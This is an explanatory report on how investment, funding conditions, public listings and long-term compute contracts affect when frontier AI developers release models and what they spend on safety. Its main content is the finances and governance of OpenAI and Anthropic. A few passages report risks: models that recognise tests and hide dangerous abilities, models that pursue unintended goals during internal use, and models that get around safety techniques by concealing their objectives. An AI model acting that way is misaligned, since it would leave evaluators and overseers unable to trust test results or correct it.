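# How private capital, compute commitments and government contracts affect when frontier AI developers release models and what they spend on safety

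## The four channels and how a release decision is made

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train models and run them for customers. Compute costs so much that most developers cannot pay for it from sales alone, so they take investment, borrow or rent from companies that borrow, and sign long contracts for computing capacity. Some also sell to governments.

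Each of these arrangements gives somebody outside the company an interest in when its next model comes out and how much it spends on the model's safety. The usual worry is that they lead developers to release too soon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, notes that developers who hold a model back for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. But these arrangements can also support caution. A developer with enough cash to last for years can afford to release late, spare compute can go to testing, and a government buyer can insist on checks that ordinary customers never ask for.

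### Four kinds of money and obligation

Equity is money that investors pay for a share of ownership in a company. Venture investors buy shares in young private companies and earn their return by selling them later, in a takeover or after a stock-market listing. The company never has to repay the money, so in principle investors can wait for their return. They influence the company through board seats, votes and its need to raise more money.

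Strategic equity comes from an investor that also wants to do business with the developer, often as its supplier. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the chipmaker Nvidia and Amazon, along with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing capacity from Nvidia. Sums like these tend to arrive in instalments. According to 凤凰网's *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on the news outlet The Information, Nvidia and SoftBank had each paid the last $10 billion of their $30 billion by early October 2026. A conditional tranche is an instalment that the investor pays only if the company meets a stated condition. Unlike a plain payment schedule, a condition with a deadline could affect a release date.

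Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. A lender earns interest but no share of the profits if the borrower does very well, so it cares mostly about being paid on time. In data-centre finance, the borrower is often a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one asset and owe the debt raised against it. The developer, or the cloud company that serves it, rents the building, and the rent covers the loan payments. Private credit can therefore influence a developer that hasn't borrowed anything.

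A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. The buyer must pay for much of that capacity even if it goes unused. The seller is usually a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle that owns very large data centres and rents them out. Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, but many of its own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so the pressure builds over years (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

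Government procurement is a government's purchase of goods and services, including the terms it sets. For most frontier developers, it brings in far less money than the other channels. It matters partly because those terms can cover security, testing or permitted uses, and partly because a government has powers that no private customer has. A government can hold back a model as well as speed up its release. In 2026, the US government placed an export control on Anthropic's Fable model after Amazon raised concerns about it (Fortune, 2026).

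### Who depends on whom

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older, profitable business to fund them and have grown on outside capital. OpenAI's capital is concentrated among a few investors. 凤凰网 reports that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied about 90% of a round worth roughly $122 billion.

Anthropic has raised $141 billion so far and has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the document the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its need for growth comes less from a shortage of cash than from the compute it has promised to buy. The company wrote of these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn).

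Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It also describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Because these shares carry no votes, any influence their owners have over a release must come through supply contracts and future funding.

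Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories draw on a parent's advertising and cloud profits. This long-standing contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic mostly still holds, but it weakened in 2026. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was negative at Google's parent, Alphabet, in both the second and third quarters (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and the company had raised $84.8 billion in equity in June to pay for its AI build-out. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) puts third-quarter capital spending at 121% of Alphabet's operating cash flow. Meta's free cash flow for the third quarter was negative $2.12 billion, according to *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times,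 2026) describes a plan to raise cash by selling non-voting stock, which would preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. Both parents remain profitable, but they are no longer clear examples of developers free from outside money.

xAI sits inside SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, after an all-stock merger in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a business with billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue. What SpaceX brought was Starlink, its satellite internet service, which made an operating margin of 39% on $11.4 billion of revenue in 2025. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who went through SpaceX's share prospectus, set that beside an AI segment with $3.2 billion of revenue and $12.7 billion of capital spending. By the third quarter of 2026 the segment's revenue had reached $7.56 billion for the quarter, against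 $16.44 billion of capital spending, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reported. SpaceX now has public shareholders of its own, and in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) the company lists access to financing "on acceptable terms" among its uncertainties.

Some companies supply or invest in their own rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Amazon has put $50 billion into OpenAI, owns part of Anthropic, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and sells competing models. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to release a model earlier or later, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was acting as a shareholder, supplier or competitor.

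### From the end of training to general release

A model begins with pre-training, in which it learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A developer with more chips can finish sooner, or train a larger model in the same time, without cutting any tests. An earlier release therefore does not by itself show that a developer took less care. Most safety work happens in the steps below, which overlap in practice and vary between companies.

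1. Post-training and internal testing go together. Staff refine the model for its intended uses, test it, and refine it again until it meets their specification. Model evaluations measure what it can do, dangerous things included. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. A company in a hurry can run fewer rounds, or test an early version and not repeat the tests on the near-final one.

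2. Employees start to use the model, sometimes well before any customer sees it. In METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, the evaluation group METR argues that this step carries risks of its own: thieves may steal the model, staff may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works on the company's systems. METR wants tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. A developer saves time by letting staff in first and testing afterwards.

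3. Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and independent research groups, examine the near-final model. The time they have with it before release is the testing window. The company can shrink it by granting access late, and some evaluators have described windows of only days. It can also keep the window long on paper and give evaluators a limited version, or too little information to interpret what they find.

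4. Engineers add safeguards, for example filters that block harmful requests and answers, and managers decide whether the result is good enough. Most large developers have a safety framework for this decision, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do if those risks appear. Time disappears here if managers accept weaker safeguards, or judge that a borderline model has not crossed the line that calls for stronger ones.

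5. Selected users get the model before the general public does, or instead of it. This is staged release. It lets the developer watch for trouble while the number of users is small, and shortening it or skipping it brings general release forward by exactly the time saved.

6. General release follows, and after it monitoring and repair. With a closed model, which customers reach through the developer's own servers, the company can tighten filters or withdraw access. It cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so time cut from the earlier steps is harder to make up.

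How much a safety framework protects these steps depends on its wording. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, eight contain conditions for halting development, and nine specify when or how often evaluations must happen. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Somebody still has to decide what "sufficiently" means, and all twelve companies provide for updating their frameworks, so a company under deadline pressure may be able to change a rule instead of breaking it. California's Senate Bill 53 makes it riskier to ignore a framework, because it requires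 large developers to publish one and comply with it.

### What to measure

The two outcomes that matter are release timing and safety investment. Safety investment is the money, staff and compute a developer puts into finding and reducing the harms of its models.

The public launch date is the least informative measure of release timing. The gap between successive models shows a developer's pace, but a shorter gap can reflect faster training, less testing or both. The time from the end of training to release is more informative, though developers seldom publish when training ended. The testing window is better still where evaluators disclose it. Internal use can begin long before launch, so a company might postpone a public release while still using the model to build the next one. The postponement would then delay customers' access but little else.

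Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. Ten testers with good software can do more in two weeks than three testers did in six. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to tell a test from real use, which can hide dangerous abilities, so two weeks of testing may provide less assurance than it used to.

Safety investment can be measured as an amount or as a share of total spending, and the two can move in opposite directions. A developer that raises its safety budget from $50 million to $200 million while its total spending grows from $500 million to $5 billion has quadrupled the amount but cut the share from 10% to 4%. Whether that counts as more safety depends on whether the work required grows with the number of models and users or stays roughly fixed. It can also be unclear which costs belong in the safety budget. Training a model to follow instructions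 reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can book the cost as safety or product development. Outsiders often have to rely on headcounts, published research or the promises in a safety framework, none of which directly measures spending.

### Obligation, change and cause

A claim that finance has affected safety combines three separate claims, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

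- An obligation or incentive exists. Contracts, company filings and tender documents can establish this.
- Behaviour changed. This takes a record from before and after: a shorter testing window, a smaller safety team, a launch that moved.
- The obligation caused the change. This takes some reason to think that the developer would have acted differently without it.

Anthropic's statement that it must expand revenue rapidly is strong evidence for an incentive, but it includes no release date or safety budget. Anthropic could meet the same need by raising prices, signing longer contracts with customers or selling more of an existing model, none of which requires an early launch.

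Causation is the hardest to show because other factors can also lead to earlier releases or shorter testing. Competition would hurry even a developer with no debt, and founders who want to reach a goal first would hurry without pressure from investors. Better tools can also shorten testing without making it worse.

Capital and testing time can be correlated even when capital has no effect on testing. Suppose that in 2023 a hypothetical developer, Alder, has raised $1 billion, has one serious rival and tests its new model for twelve weeks. By 2026 it has raised $50 billion, has five rivals and tests for four weeks. New software replaced five weeks of manual work, and managers cut another three weeks when they heard that a rival was about to launch. The investors never asked about the release date, and their money had no effect on testing time. Causation might even run the other way, if investors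 put money in because Alder released good models quickly.

Comparing Alder with a hypothetical second developer, Birch, that had the same rivals and software but no new financing would help. If Birch also went from twelve weeks to four, Alder's new money explains none of its reduction. If Birch stopped at seven, the three-week difference is a reasonable first estimate of the money's effect. No such comparison is available among real frontier developers, because there are few of them, they differ in almost every respect, and capital, capability and rivalry have grown together at all of them.

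The substitutes are internal documents that record why managers chose a date, and natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the finances of some companies but not those of similar companies. These mostly come from other industries. Theorists also use race models, which describe mathematically how competitors who gain by arriving first may trade safety for speed. These models can show that pressure would shorten testing if their assumptions hold, but not that any company has shortened its testing for that reason.

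## Equity investors, funding conditions and public listings

No document that OpenAI, Anthropic or their investors have published gives a shareholder the right to set a model's launch date, although OpenAI and Amazon have redacted one clause that might come close to doing so. Investors mostly rely on less direct means. They can make a payment conditional on the company doing something first, vote for directors if their shares carry votes, or sell their shares.

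### The conditions on OpenAI's money

The clearest published funding condition concerned OpenAI's legal structure. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April and the rest in December. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) makes the size of the December payment depend on a "recapitalization" of OpenAI's for-profit arm, a change to the way its owners shared in its profits. The payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed this by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion if it missed the deadline.

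OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, and other investors brought the total to $41 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). With up to $20 billion at stake, OpenAI had a strong reason to finish the restructuring by the deadline. But it may well have wanted a more conventional share structure anyway, so the sequence of events doesn't show how much the deadline mattered. The funding condition did not require OpenAI to release a product or reach a level of sales.

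SoftBank's terms were looser the following year. *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) describes three payments of $10 billion, due in April, July and October 2026, subject only to "customary closing conditions". A stock-market listing could bring the dates forward. *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) reports that SoftBank made the July payment on schedule with money it had borrowed for the purpose. An investor with loans to repay has some reason to want shares that it can easily sell, and so to favour a listing, but that is very different from demanding that OpenAI release a model sooner.

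In OpenAI's 2026 round, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at the end of March and another $35 billion later, "when certain conditions are met", according to its announcement. Shortly before the companies signed, The Information reported that the $35 billion might depend on a public listing or on a milestone in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* repeated the claim and noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

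The technology news site GeekWire went through the signed terms. Amazon can buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, and either of two events obliges it to buy them:

- OpenAI moves to list its shares. After OpenAI gives notice of a confidential filing, Amazon has four weeks to pay, or until five business days after the public prospectus if that is later.
- A "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon then has five business days to pay. The companies redacted the definition of this event from the public filing.

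The commitment expires at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends. Some reporters guessed that the hidden event is AGI. GeekWire took a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as evidence against this: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." The remark doesn't settle the question, because a deal that pays out when AGI is reached is different from one that stops then.

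How the redacted clause affects release timing depends on its content. A revenue or product target would give OpenAI a direct reason to launch something. A capability milestone would give it a reason to build a stronger model before 2029, but perhaps not to release it, if a model used only by OpenAI's staff could meet the definition.

The clause may no longer matter, because 凤凰网's figures for the round imply that Amazon had paid its full $50 billion by early October 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June but had not published a prospectus, so the listing clause would not yet have forced Amazon to pay. Amazon may have chosen to buy early, or the hidden event may have occurred.

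### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. It published its S-1 on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. The basic offering that Anthropic (2026) announced that day was 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion, which is the figure news reports usually give for the proceeds. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more shares, bringing the offering to $93.5 billion, and seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

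Some of this cash replaced funding that came with conditions. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion at the listing instead. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved a $20 billion pool of financing that Anthropic could have drawn on later if it met conditions. Zinner calculates that these two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional funding into cash. AMD's conditions were about chips rather than models, so they could have sped up a release only indirectly, by leaving Anthropic with more hardware to use profitably.

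A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic's risk section is unusually long, at 69,800 words against 15,600 in Meta's listing document, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Several of the warnings bear on testing. In passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so a model with unintended goals could undermine that work. It also wrote that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how far they share their developers' aims "may decline as a result". Anthropic conceded that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete", as quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes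 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026).

Mowshowitz thought the document still understated the danger. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If so, the listing affected what Anthropic tells investors, which doesn't show that it affected how Anthropic tests. Risk sections are poor evidence about testing in any case. Lawyers draft them partly to protect the company against later claims that it hid something, and a company can warn of a danger at length without spending more to prevent it.

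### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders hold Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the general vote however many of them exist. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic warned buyers they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. However, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

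According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both in non-voting shares. Suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, although Zinner points out that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

The founders' majority of the general vote lets them choose only three of the seven directors. The other four are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and existing trustees appoint new ones. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben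 Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust can influence model releases only through the directors it elects. If the trustees thought a new model needed two more months of testing, they would have to persuade or replace those directors, who would then have to overrule Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a fellow director. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make the decision. Management probably decides unless the board intervenes, and the board may have little time to do so if it learns of a problem shortly before launch.

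All seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, could also dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A single dissenting founder could prevent the dissolution, but trustees who know it is possible might hesitate to start a fight they could lose.

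Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit, the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This legal duty gives cautious directors some protection, because they could cite it if shareholders complained that delaying a model had lost revenue. But the duty doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. Directors could also use it to defend a quick release, by arguing that a careful company has to stay competitive to have any influence over how AI develops.

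### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI has a more direct way to stop a release. Ordinarily, under its safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also has a Safety and Security Committee, which Stokel-Walker reports can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The foundation holds a 26% stake in the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

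The committee's explicit authority to halt a release comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general over its October 2025 restructuring. Up to $20 billion of SoftBank's money depended on OpenAI completing that restructuring by a deadline. SoftBank's condition had nothing to do with safety, but it may have helped to strengthen the committee's authority, because it gave OpenAI a reason to restructure and so gave the attorney general a chance to ask for something in return.

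The committee's independence in a dispute is less certain. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also depends heavily on its stake. OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Aprill also notes that these companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed. The public might therefore never learn that a committee had disputed a launch, or how the dispute ended.

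### The 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Investors pressed for Altman's return and the directors gave way, but these events only partly support the common account of a victory of investors over safety. Employees were in revolt at the same time, and nobody can say whether the board would have held out against either group alone. The later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety or a dispute over a model's release. Stokel-Walker notes that the precise dynamics remain contested.

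The crisis is better evidence about who controls a company than about when it releases models. A board that can legally dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last if staff and funders side with him. Directors who tried to block a launch at either company could fail for the same reason. Anthropic's founders also hold a voting majority, which Altman did not need in 2023, so a board that challenged them would face their votes as well as informal pressure.

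### Whether a listing speeds up releases

Some argue that a public listing weakens safety because, once a company's shares trade every day, holding back a model immediately and visibly lowers the share price. Legal experts told NPR that this pressure could cloud safety decisions, and Tallarita expects that investors would push back if such decisions hurt profits. In *The real reason not to IPO* (2026), Albergotti contrasts the revenue models and Wall Street analysts that come with a listing with the early years of OpenAI and Anthropic, when they were essentially research laboratories.

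Investors can be demanding, as the response to Anthropic's third-quarter results shows. Revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz called this "not good growth", and prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. He attributed the slowdown partly to a period when its models were weak relative to its rivals', and thought the markets would have fallen further if people hadn't already known about that. On this account, investors reward a company for currently having the best model on sale, and a long release delay puts that position at risk. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is telling investors in its S-1 that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own AI research.

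The most common reply to concerns about shareholder pressure is that founders can keep control. Shareholders who can't elect any director against the founders' wishes can't punish them for a late release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), suggests that this could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns. Such control is no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

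Founder control protects the company from outside shareholders, but the founders are large shareholders themselves. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive but doesn't remove it, since a founder may also care how much there is to give away.

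Market pressure can also reach a developer through employees who own shares, and voting control doesn't prevent this. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, and those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. The people who run safety tests, and the managers who act on the results, can now see the market price of their shares every day, which could make them more reluctant to recommend a delay. But the listing could also make staff more willing to object or resign, if they have already sold enough shares to be financially secure.

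A stronger reply is that Anthropic has ample cash, at least for the next year or two. The listing nearly doubled its cash on hand. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for compute, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company could release a major model several months late and still pay its bills, so in that respect the listing probably gave it more freedom to wait. Amodei made this argument at the Nasdaq ceremony on 19 November, saying that the new money strengthened the company's resolve and that "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

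Amodei promised there to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe. Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 a few weeks earlier that Anthropic would not slow its general pace of development unless the rest of the industry did too. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic could hold back a model that failed its tests while still trying to build the next one as fast as its rivals. Neither statement covers the more difficult case, in which a model's test results are ambiguous and a competitor is about to launch.

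The last reply is that investors are partly buying Anthropic's reputation for safety, so a careless release would cost them more than a late one. The market evidence for this is mixed. Shares in AI-related companies fell on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to slow down (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Two months later, investors bought a record amount of Anthropic stock.

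Investors may not have expected much of a slowdown. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said investors would not necessarily mind calls for one unless the companies meant to stop listing, buying compute and training models, and "that's not what they're saying". The successful sale therefore shows that investors will tolerate talk of caution, but not how they would react to a costly delay.

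Altman, by contrast, put OpenAI's listing back to at least 2027, saying in an interview published on the same day as Amodei's essay that a listing now would be "ill-advised". He also agreed that the industry should pace its development. He may have expected public shareholders to make caution harder, but companies postpone listings for many reasons, including their own finances and the state of the market. Randall does not link the delay to any model's release date.

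The postponement creates a rough comparison between a listed developer and a private one that compete for many of the same customers, though their cash and control structures also differ. Anthropic had been public for barely two weeks by early December, which is too short a time to draw conclusions from the comparison.

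## Long-term compute contracts

Anthropic's listing raised about $117 billion. The company has committed to pay other firms almost eight times that amount, mostly for compute, while most of its customers can leave at any time. This position puts some pressure on a developer to sell a finished model as soon as it can, but the payments due during a delay are a poor measure of what the delay costs.

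### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's total compute commitments rose with each draft of its prospectus. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the first version, filed in October 2026, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. A week later the total was $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By 10 November it had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

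Three cloud companies account for $276.2 billion, on terms Sean describes. The agreements with SpaceX are looser, according to 钛媒体's Chinese report on the November filing, *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference between its spending and the minimum |
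| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period |

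Some of the wider total is also not firmly committed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion came with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site. Only about $4.3 billion of that was due in the first twelve months, out of the $69.8 billion Anthropic owed for that period, so the company has far more room to get out of its later commitments than its first-year ones. The total also excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

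### Revenue that customers can withdraw

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and about 80% of it came from businesses that pay based on usage. Its contracts for future sales were worth only $10.8 billion in June, about 2% of the cloud purchases that Kahn counted.

The mismatch has been less severe in practice than that comparison suggests. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the next three months, much of it from customers who were free to spend less. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

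This may not last. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which the consultancy Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Those contracts pass part of its own obligation on to them.

The payment schedule shows roughly how fast Anthropic's revenue must grow to meet these commitments. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. That leaves about $381 billion for the following three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, so it would have to rise by about 70% just to cover these payments. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, and $1.72 in the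 third. To return to two dollars, it would need about $234 billion a year, well over three times its third-quarter rate.

Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, so a tripling over several years is plausible. But it probably requires models that customers prefer to the alternatives every year. When obligations run to 2045, a long spell of weak models harms a developer much more than launching one good model two months late.

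Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. If it has kept to this, it should be able to pay for its compute through an ordinary release delay. But he said this in December 2025, before Anthropic signed its current agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and outsiders cannot check which forecast those agreements are based on.

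Anthropic could also cut some of its spending. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) gives $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure in the same period, so Kahn's figure probably includes other research costs. Serving customers cost only $2.4 billion, so by either figure most of the computing seems to have gone into future models. If sales fell, Anthropic could move research onto capacity it has to pay for anyway and let its short-term rentals lapse. That would protect its cash but slow its next model, and safety researchers could lose chips along with everyone else.

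### OpenAI's revised totals

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its current obligations are harder to determine. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, more than 13 times OpenAI's revenue for 2025. By February 2026, the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, according to press reports.

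The lower figure covers fewer years, and the earlier total included preliminary agreements that might never have become binding, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI cancelled $800 billion of contracts. But the revision suggests that a headline commitment can be much less firm than it sounds, and that a developer under strain may scale back its plans before it rushes a model's release.

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts that became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and were summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors. About half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its shareholders. With a gap that size, OpenAI would have needed outside money in 2025 even if it had released every model on time. Its compute bills therefore made it more dependent on investors'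 confidence than on any single launch.

### What a delay of 60 to 90 days would cost

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are a useful example because both companies have disclosed the terms. SpaceX's prospectus of May 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The figure in the title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) assumes the full three years. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that, because of the notice period, SpaceX could hold Anthropic to at most about $3.8 billion. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that SpaceX then amended the prospectus so that neither side could give notice in the first three months. That would roughly double the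 amount SpaceX could hold Anthropic to.

The companies have since enlarged the deal. It was worth up to $84.5 billion in September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), and up to $120.5 billion by the end of October. Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver the last of the capacity in December 2026, after which it will pay about $3.1 billion a month. The terms for leaving have also changed. There are now two agreements, and Anthropic can give notice from January 2027 on one and from March 2027 on the other, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). With 90 days' notice, it could end the first in early April and the second at the end of May.

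If Anthropic finished a model in December 2026 and held it back for 60 to 90 days, it would pay SpaceX between $6.2 billion and $9.3 billion over that time. Amodei has proposed a wait of about that length before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If the year's $70.7 billion of commitments falls due evenly, Anthropic would pay all its suppliers a total of between $11.6 billion and $17.4 billion over the same period.

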